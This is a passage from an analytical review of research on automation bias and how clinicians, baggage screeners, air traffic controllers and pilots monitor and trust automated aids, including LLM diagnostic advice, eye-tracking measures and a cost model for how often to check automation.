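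Other studies count how often clinicians agree with an AI's wrong answer. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees do so more often. But some of that agreement can be coincidence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counted any response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. That includes responses from residents who would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose the AI suggests a wrong category that juniors working alone choose 20% of the time and seniors 5%. Juniors will seem four times as biased even if both groups ignore the AI. The reverse problem arose with the baggage screeners, whose skill led them to agree with their aid's correct advice.

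The same review reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. It also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten. That is possible only if unaided accuracy was 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds. A tenfold increase in odds would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%.

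### Physicians with language models

Unlike a mark on an X-ray image, advice from a large language model comes in fluent prose, often with reasons. Several trials in 2025 and 2026 tested what happens when this advice is wrong.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

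The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points and first-choice accuracy by about 29 points in the other cases.

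This is good evidence that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by wrong advice. But like Dratsch's experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so some of the difference reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. Each group also had only 22 physicians, so comparing juniors with seniors would have left about 11 in each cell.

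A larger trial with a newer model, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also an automated aid. If the other models make the same error as ChatGPT-5.1, the light may well be green, and physicians who have come to depend on it could check less than before.

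In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what physicians answered alone, which neither trial did. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

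Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The benefit was large partly because physicians had far more chances to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. A less accurate group that switched at the same two rates would have had even more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

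These physicians were selective, in that they gave up correct answers only about 55% as readily as wrong ones. If Dratsch's readers had been equally selective, their estimated losses from wrong suggestions would change considerably, to about 12 points for inexperienced readers, 15 for moderately experienced readers and 18 for very experienced readers. The data are therefore compatible with senior readers losing more, even though inexperienced readers would still have switched more readily.

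Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and in two of the 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it contains none. The causation might also run the other way. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read them generously. Inexperience can't be the main explanation, since at least 33 of the 46 physicians had four or more years' experience after residency.

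Making their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have protected these physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. The researchers expected this of laypeople but found it in physicians too. In a clinic, doctors don't have to write down a diagnosis before reading the AI's.

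Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the format of the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, already an old model when the paper appeared. One group saw a single diagnosis, a second saw a ranked list of five, and a third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help.

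When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, about 30% of answers matched the diagnosis in the groups that saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. In the group that saw a list of diagnoses, 80% matched the top one. If the format caused all of that difference, its effect was larger than the gap between Dratsch's least and most experienced readers. But GPT-4 made different errors in each format. It was wrong in seven cases with lists (judged by the top diagnosis), five with single diagnoses and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the 80% may partly reflect harder cases. Some radiologists would also have made the same errors without help.

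Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician with a real patient can ask another question or order a test. The physician may also be tired and have less time to check the AI's answer.

### Tests of whether seniority matters

Few of the trials with language models have enough people to test whether seniority changes the effect of an aid. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested this with 42 orthopaedic physicians of intermediate or senior rank, who diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease, first alone and then on the same day with a language model. The interaction between rank and assistance was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), but the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect one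 and that the result doesn't show that the groups benefited equally. They also left out junior physicians, who might have differed most, and measured overall accuracy, not how physicians responded to wrong advice.

Spitzer and colleagues divided their radiologists into 46 with less than 12 years in radiology and 53 with 12 or more, and found that the formats had largely similar effects in both groups. That comparison is little evidence about juniors, because it counts a radiologist with ten years' experience as less experienced. If most of the effect of experience comes in the first year or two, both groups would be past it. In a 2024 study, Yu and colleagues likewise found that radiologists' experience poorly predicted how AI affected them.

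Years in the job may also be a poor guide to unaided accuracy on the cases at hand, which is what matters in the formulas. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians, most of them highly experienced, in late 2025. Without AI advice, their decisions on complex cases varied widely and were often poor. The AI's advice was good overall but also weaker on complex cases. An aid that fails on the same cases as senior staff can't correct their errors there, even if it is more accurate on average.

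### New and experienced screeners

Baggage screening is a clearer example of juniors gaining more from automation. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested working screeners with a system that detects explosives. With the system, screeners with less than a year in the job found many more bombs, and more bare explosives (explosive material without the other parts of a bomb). Experienced screeners already found bombs well without help and improved only on bare explosives.

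This fits the idea that domain expertise helps when there is something to recognise. A bomb has wires, a detonator and a power source, and screeners learn what these look like. Bare explosives have none of them, so experience helps less and the system can help more. The aid in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* likewise seemed to help students more than it helped screeners.

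However, the screeners came from two airports and differed in their experience with automated aids as well as in length of service, so some of the apparent effect of tenure could be due to that experience or to the airport. The result also concerns the system's overall benefit, so it doesn't show that new screeners' performance would suffer more when the system misses a bomb.

### Bombs that the system missed

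In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested what screeners do when a decision support system misses a bomb. They analysed results from 98 certified screeners, 47 of whom had been in the job for less than a year. Each screener saw 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb built into an electronic device. The system put red frames on 12 of these 16 images and on 34 images without bombs. The researchers told the screeners how often the system was right.

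Some screeners worked without the system and saw the devices in separate trays. A second group used the system with devices in trays, and a third used it with devices packed inside bags, where the bombs were harder to see. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Result with the system | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners passed as safe | 42% | 54% |
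| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if staff searched every flagged bag | 85% | 80% |

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unflagged bombs because they relied too much on the system, but their results suggest a smaller effect. Screeners with the system found 54% of the bombs in trays. Screeners without it found significantly fewer, so they must have missed more than 46% of all bombs. Screeners with the system missed 60% of the unflagged bombs. If those bombs were about as hard to see as the others, the system can have added at most 14 percentage points to that rate, and most of the misses would have happened without it.

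The 82% has no such check, because nobody searched for devices inside bags without the system. Screeners may have trusted the absence of a frame more when they couldn't judge the image themselves, as the researchers believe, or the bombs may simply have been too hard to see.

Ignoring true alarms did more damage. The screeners could tell real bombs from false alarms to some extent. With devices in trays, they reported 58% of the flagged bombs but only 13% of the flagged harmless images. But they dismissed so many true alarms that they and the system together found fewer bombs than the 75% the system flagged alone. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend a further search of every flagged bag. Hättenschwiler and colleagues also found that detection was better when the machine's alarm determined the outcome, though with slightly more false alarms.

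An alarm can also draw attention away from a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners using a system that detected only explosives. Screeners missed more knives when the system framed a harmless part of a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. The researchers had warned them that this could happen and given them 66 practice images with feedback. They cite an earlier experiment in which students looking for knives missed most of them when an aid marked the wrong place. Misplaced marks therefore led both students and professionals to miss more knives, but the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because the students' aid was meant to find knives and the screeners knew that their system wasn't.

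## How experts and novices monitor automation

When a professional misses a failure, researchers can't tell from the error alone whether the person looked at the right instrument. They have used eye trackers on controllers, pilots and students to find out whether people with an aid look less often, or look and fail to notice.

### What an eye tracker records

The eyes move in quick jumps and rest briefly between them. People take in most visual detail during these rests, called fixations. Researchers divide a display into areas, such as a single gauge or the whole radar screen, and record the fixations on each.

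*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes several measures based on eye-tracking records. Percent dwell time is the share of task time a person spends looking at an area. Neglect latency is the time between one look at an area and the next, so it falls as the sampling rate (the number of looks per minute) rises.

Two people can have the same dwell time and monitor very differently. In a hypothetical example, two pilots each spend 10% of their time looking at a gauge. One looks for half a second every five seconds, and the other looks for six seconds once a minute. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds, which is how long Skitka's students had to respond, the first pilot will always look at the gauge in time. The second will look in time for only about 27% of faults.

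Many eye-tracking studies also depend on what *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* calls the strong eye-mind hypothesis, the idea that people process whatever they are looking at. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons to doubt it. Pilots' minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, and a pilot who is working out a complicated radio instruction may stare at a display without reading it. People also miss things in plain view, as in a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, where almost half of the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through it. Conversely, pilots can notice a change out of the corner of an eye without fixating on it.

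### Controllers who missed a conflict

The best evidence linking experts' eye movements to missed failures comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would mostly watch the traffic and step in only when necessary. The participants had to detect conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

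In the first experiment, a reliable aid that pointed out conflicts improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid failed to point out one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better when they worked without the aid.

The eye movements suggest why. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than under manual control, while those who caught it showed no such drop. The comparison is between each controller's own looking with and without the aid, so the drop can't simply mean that those who missed the conflict always look at the radar less.

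Metzger's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, also reports that eye movements could explain professional controllers' poorer detection with unreliable automation. The thesis and the later paper probably share data, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

There was only one missed conflict, and dividing the controllers by whether they caught it leaves few in each subgroup. The finding would be stronger if a direct comparison showed a larger drop among those who missed it.

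Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found a similar pattern in students. They repeated the MATB comparison of constant and variable reliability, using an eye tracker. Under constant reliability, students looked at the gauges less often and their detection was poorer. So an aid can reduce looking in both students and experts, but the two experiments can't show which group reduces it more because the tasks differ. A radar screen is the controller's main source of information, while monitoring the MATB's gauges is one of several small tasks.

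Controllers may also look at the radar less because they are busy looking at something else. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close together, although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that controllers who spend time examining the conflicts the tool presents may have less time to search for conflicts themselves. If so, such a tool could lead controllers to search less without making them complacent, and telling them to trust it less might not help.

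### Pilots who looked and did not act

In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display of the MATB, so that participants had them in view while they tracked. Participants still missed failures of the automation, which suggests that looking away from the gauges is not the only cause.

Airline pilots can also look directly at a sign of trouble without acting on it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 pilots as they flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. Mumaw and Billman describe one event in which the researchers put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this mode, the aircraft does not begin its planned descent. The display showed the mode, and the pilots needed to switch to VNAV PTH before the descent was due.

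Four of the 20 pilots made sure that the aircraft was in the right mode. Nine of the others looked at the wrong mode shown on the display but did nothing about it. Anyone judging the pilots by eye movements alone would have credited these nine with checking the mode.

The pilots' errors resemble those of the Berlin students who opened all the readings they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. But the cause may differ, because the students had passed a test on the faults, while some of the pilots may not have understood the mode. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why it had stayed level. Scanning more often wouldn't have helped them without better knowledge of what the mode does.

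Pilots who have flown for years can still lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to interpret a display. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures to find where monitoring failed. An experimenter can briefly hide the display and ask the pilot for the current value of a flight parameter, ask afterwards what each mode does, and check whether the pilot takes the right action.

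Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, tried to identify the type of detection failure from gaze patterns. Their best model sorted responses to warnings into four types with 80% precision, so roughly one in five of its labels was wrong. That could be accurate enough to show which problem is most common in a group, but it isn't accurate enough for a trainer to rely on when judging a single miss.

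### Whether experts scan differently

There is some evidence that experts look at instruments differently from novices. Mumaw and Billman cite work suggesting that skilled pilots make shorter fixations, possibly because they can read an instrument faster. They also cite a 1997 study by Bellenkes and colleagues, in which more experienced pilots also looked at instruments related to the main ones for the task. For example, a pilot watching airspeed might also look at the aircraft's pitch, which affects it.

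Experts' shorter fixations make dwell time a poor basis for comparing them with novices. An expert who can read a gauge in half the time a novice needs can look at it just as often and show half the dwell time. A researcher who saw only the dwell time might wrongly conclude that the expert had become complacent.

Some of this skill may be teachable. In *Using Eye Movement Data Visualization to Enhance Training of Air Traffic Controllers*, Kang and Landry showed novices the paths that expert controllers' eyes took across the radar. The novices then reported fewer conflicts that weren't there. This is useful in training, but a person could learn to raise fewer false alarms without getting better at catching the conflicts that an aid misses.

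In *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, Barzantny (2024) found that gaze behaviour predicted how well people monitored, but warned that any interpretation must take account of the system's design, the difficulty of the task and the person's prior knowledge. A scan that works well for a controller may therefore work badly for a student who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Some recent eye-tracking studies include no experts. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) tested 24 novices on six 16-minute radar scenarios. They varied the amount of traffic and the complexity of the airspace, and recorded fixations, blinks and pupil size. This is a good design for studying how workload relates to errors, but it would need a comparison group of trained controllers, and an aid that sometimes fails,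 to show whether expertise changes how people monitor automation.

Pilots can also monitor an aircraft through the feel of its controls. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine, and the autopilot kept steering against the resulting roll. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand might have felt that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

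In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, van den Eijkel (2023) had 20 airline pilots fly with and without an autopilot and exposed them to an engine failure and a build-up of ice. Detection times with and without the autopilot didn't differ significantly for the engine failure, and the difference for ice was only marginally significant. But pilots whose hands were resting on the controls detected problems significantly faster. If the pilots chose where to put their hands, those who kept them on the controls may have been more watchful anyway. Even so, an eye tracker alone would miss any monitoring that pilots do by touch.

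### What pilots say they do

Experienced pilots describe many habits that should protect them against complacency. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots, about 4.5% of those at a major airline. Over three-quarters had flown their current type of aircraft for more than two years. Some said they announced each mode change aloud or confirmed every computer entry with the other pilot. Others compared the computer's arrival times and fuel figures with their own checks. One pilot described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" when it was changing modes.

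In the survey, 85.3% of pilots also reported flying by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and only 6.2% said they switched the automation on as soon as possible after take-off.

Other comments in the same survey were less reassuring. One pilot, who had 36 years' experience in jets and assessed other pilots for the airline, wrote that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data. Another said that some pilots cross-check very well and others not at all. People may describe their own habits more generously than their colleagues', and pilots who have a strategy against complacency have more to write when asked an open question about strategies.

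The answers are also hard to reconcile with the 747 simulation, in which 16 of 20 pilots left the autopilot in the wrong mode. The survey covered different pilots, and some of them may check every mode. Others may misremember what they check, as pilots did after the false fire warning. Bhana credits the coping strategies to experience. To test that, researchers would need to record how often new and experienced pilots actually check.

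In the self-reports, many pilots said they watched most closely where they expected the automation to go wrong, such as during changes of mode. Mumaw and Billman describe a similar finding from a 2015 study by Casner and Schooler, in which pilots seemed able to suppress mind-wandering when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. If experts check less overall because they save their attention for risky moments, a low average rate of checking may be a sign of skill.

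### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued more generally that checking automation infrequently isn't necessarily a fault. People who monitor automation usually have other work, and each check takes time from it. A sensible person will therefore check a very reliable system only occasionally, and will miss some failures that occur between checks. Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Researchers have to show that the person checked too rarely, given how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much time a check takes.

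A simple model shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose that a person checks a system every *T* minutes, and that each check costs *c* in lost attention to other work. The system fails at random λ times per minute on average, and each failure does harm *D* for every minute that it goes unnoticed. On average, a failure will have lasted for half the interval between checks when the person finds it. The total cost per minute is then:

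*c*/*T* + λ × *D* × *T*/2

Checking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*D*)).

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and 20 points for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. If the system fails on average once every ten minutes, the best interval between checks is one minute. If it fails once every 1,000 minutes, the best interval is ten minutes. A system that is 100 times as reliable therefore needs a tenth as many checks.

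| Time between checks | Cost per minute, one failure in 10 minutes | Cost per minute, one failure in 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| 10 minutes | 10.1 | 0.20 |
| 60 minutes | 60.0 | 0.62 |

Suppose a student checks the more reliable system every minute, one captain checks it every ten minutes and another checks it every hour. Ten minutes is the right interval. The captain who checks hourly does so too seldom and incurs about three times the minimum total loss, though still less than the student, who checks far too often. Checking less than students therefore doesn't by itself show whether experts are well calibrated or careless.

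The first captain could also look careless in a laboratory. If he kept checking every ten minutes and the system failed as often, his losses would be five times the student's. His habit would suit the cockpit, where failures are much rarer than in the experiment. He would have a problem only if he didn't adapt after a few failures.

How often a person should check an automated system depends on its failure rate multiplied by the harm each failure does per minute, so even a highly reliable system may need frequent checks. If a system fails 10,000 times less often but each failure does 10,000 times as much harm per minute, the person should check as often as before. A collision between two aircraft would be a disaster, so air traffic controllers may need to keep searching the radar even if their aid almost never misses a conflict.

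Under the model, experts should also sometimes look more often but for less time in total. If expertise halves the effort of each check, the best number of checks rises by about 41%, while the total effort falls by about 29%. If that effort is mainly time spent looking, an expert who monitors well will have a higher sampling rate and a lower dwell time than a novice. Shorter fixations, which some researchers regard as a mark of skill in pilots, make this possible.

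The right amount of checking changes again if failures have a deadline, as they do in many experiments. Suppose that a failure does no harm if someone catches it within ten seconds and a fixed amount of harm otherwise. Spacing the checks more than ten seconds apart reduces the effort and the number of failures caught in the same proportion, so it is best either to check every ten seconds or not to check at all. With one failure every ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed failure outweighs the effort of 60 checks. With one every 1,000 minutes, the harm must outweigh the effort of 6,000 checks.

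In many student experiments, participants lose nothing when they miss a gauge, so it isn't clear how much a miss should count when judging their monitoring. Someone who ignores the gauges may have correctly concluded that they don't matter much, or may have forgotten about them. Researchers could set a clear penalty by paying participants for each task and deducting a known amount for each missed failure.

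Setting a standard for how often people should look is much harder in real workplaces, because nobody knows the exact failure rate of every system or can easily put a price on a collision. Researchers often compare monitoring with an aid to monitoring under manual control instead. This shows that an aid changes behaviour, but not how often people should look. Controllers without an aid must search the radar to find every conflict, while those with one need that search only to catch what the aid misses, so it is reasonable for them to look somewhat less. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid, but that alone doesn't show that they had looked too little.

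### Telling calibration from carelessness

Researchers could distinguish a calibrated captain from a careless one by changing the failure rate and how serious a missed failure is, then recording how each person's checking changes. In the example with one failure every 1,000 minutes, a calibrated captain would check about every ten minutes. If failures became 100 times as common, he would move towards checking every minute. A careless captain would check rarely in both conditions. The same test on students would show whether they adjust as well as captains do or check more often all the time.

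The participants would need to know the failure rate, or have enough time to learn it. Otherwise, a captain might seldom check the aid because he wrongly believed that failures were very rare. He would be poorly calibrated, but he would need better information about the system rather than more discipline. Researchers should therefore ask participants how often they expect the aid to fail. In a second experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson in 2004, complacency was more likely when people had no explanation for the aid's behaviour, which suggests that such information matters.

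Recording what people do with the time they save would also help. If a captain checks the automation less and handles his other tasks better, he may have made a good trade. Skitka's students showed little sign of such a trade.

Finally, researchers would have to distinguish reading a display from only looking at it. Otherwise, a pilot who looks at the mode every minute without taking it in would count as more careful than one who reads it every five minutes. Researchers could hide the display at random moments and ask participants for its current values, or include harmless discrepancies that anyone who read the display would notice.

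## Trust and confidence in questionnaires and advice studies

Researchers study how far people trust an aid by asking them to rate their trust, or by giving them advice and recording how far they change their minds. Eye movements show only where people look, not how far they trust what the aid tells them. A survey takes minutes instead of a day in a simulator, so it can include professionals who would never volunteer for a longer experiment.

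### Ratings of trust and weight on advice

Trust questionnaires measure trust either in automation in general or in one system. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used both kinds with US Army aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Before the experiment, the aviators rated six statements about technology in general on a scale of 1 to 5. After each time they used the automation, they rated 12 statements expressing trust or distrust on a scale of 1 to 7.

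Advice studies measure behaviour. In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), *Algorithm appreciation*, people made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The measure is how far they moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, reads advice that he weighs 170 and settles on 156, they have given the advice a weight of 30%. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically give another person's advice a weight of 30–35%.

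Two people can give advice the same, accurate trust rating and still rationally give it different weights, because the right weight also depends on how accurate each person is alone. Suppose a person's guesses have a typical error of *s*, the advice has a typical error of *a*, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²). If the advice is typically 10 pounds out, a novice who is typically 20 pounds out should give it a weight of 80%, and an expert who is typically 5 pounds out should give it 20%.

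The same rating may also mean different things to a beginner and an experienced user. Muir and Moray (1996) found that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so the order is doubtful. But if the grounds for trust do change with experience, a beginner could rate their trust at 5 out of 7 because they hope the machine will work well, while an experienced user could give the same rating because of how it has performed.

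### Trust compared with self-confidence

The best-known account of how trust affects behaviour comes from Lee and Moray (1994). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, summarise the resulting rule: people often choose not to use automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation.

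Experts are presumably more confident in their own work than novices, so the rule predicts that they will use automation less if they trust it equally. Suppose a student and a captain both rate their trust in an autopilot at 7 out of 10, but the student's self-confidence is 5 and the captain's is 8. The student will leave the autopilot on and the captain will fly by hand. If the captain moves to an unfamiliar aircraft and his confidence drops to 6, he will start using the autopilot too, even though his trust in it hasn't changed.

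The captain would be right to fly by hand if he really is better than the autopilot. The rule leads to mistakes when confidence doesn't match skill, as when an expert is still sure of a skill that has declined.

An experiment by Logg and colleagues supports the part about self-confidence. They asked 403 people to estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making an estimate, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. A statistical model was chosen by 88% of those who could pick it or another participant's estimate, and by 66% of those who could pick it or their own. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's.

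Riley's airline pilots used automation more than students did, which seems to contradict the prediction for experts. The rule could still hold if the pilots exceeded the students more in trust than in self-confidence, or if being a pilot gave them no extra confidence at a simple computer task. But unless researchers measure both trust and self-confidence, the rule can explain any result after the fact.

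Lee and Moray's participants also don't seem to have worked as plant operators, although the researchers call them operators. People who learn to run a simulated plant in a laboratory have little time to build confidence in controlling it by hand, so the rule needs testing on people who have done the job for years.

### Army aviators' trust and their use of automation

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, on a version of the MATB with four tasks. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators could switch on automation for any task. Prompts also suggested switching it on when an aviator's performance dropped.

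Aviators with more general trust in technology gave the automation higher trust ratings. But neither their general trust nor these ratings predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted the prompts. The task they were doing mattered more. The table shows, for each task, the number of trials in which aviators switched on the automation without a prompt.

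| Task | Trials with unprompted use |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Workload predicted whether aviators accepted the prompts. They rated their workload at about 21 on average when they accepted and 16 when they did not. This fits Lee and See's objection to treating behaviour as trust, since a busy pilot may accept help from a system he doubts.

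Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but their experiment is weak evidence that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between trust and use only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or more. The aviators also rated the automation after each trial, so their ratings may reflect how the trial went rather than the attitude that guided their choices.

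The experiment did not measure self-confidence either. Under Lee and Moray's rule, use of automation depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. If the two ratings have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, trust alone has a correlation of only 0.5 with that difference. Even if aviators followed the rule perfectly, a study of this size would probably find no significant link between trust and use.

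The researchers also report that flight hours did not predict aviators' task scores. They take this to mean that flying experience did not shape how aviators used automation, which is a different claim. The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show whether students' trust ratings would have predicted their behaviour any better.

### National-security professionals who discounted advice

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 Mechanical Turk workers. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events. They then saw advice attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and could revise their answers.

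The lay participants gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave little weight to the advice from either source. This looks more like confidence in their own judgement than distrust of algorithms, though it could also be a general habit of discounting advice. Two of the four questions were outside the professionals' field, but the main analysis combined all four, so it can't show whether they resisted advice more on the questions they knew most about.

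Professionals who received algorithmic advice made less accurate forecasts than lay participants who received it, and Logg and colleagues blame this on the professionals' reluctance to use it. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. The scores for the advice itself raise doubts about this explanation:

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
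|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom formally begins leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The average of these scores is 0.68. Someone who ignored the advice and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. On the question about sanctions, anyone whose first forecast was above 12% became less accurate by moving towards the advice. The professionals may have lost accuracy by ignoring good advice about Tesla, but three events are too few to show that professionals generally lose accuracy by discounting algorithms.

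The groups also differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were on average seven years older than the lay participants. But Logg and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found a similar difference within one field. Practising attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating jury verdicts.

### Military cadets and the public

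Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

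In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates for only the trials with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did, although they scored slightly higher on trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). A single trust score also leaves out differences in what people believe. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

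Skill at the task could explain some of the cadets' advantage. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an aid. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect.

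Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft did not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But three years of news about AI mistakes could have made people more wary without teaching them how AI works.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The cadets' figure seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, although the researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. Because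 the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of these, yet the researchers counted 516. If they treated keeping a correct answer as rejecting correct advice, these percentages are a poor measure of distrust of AI.

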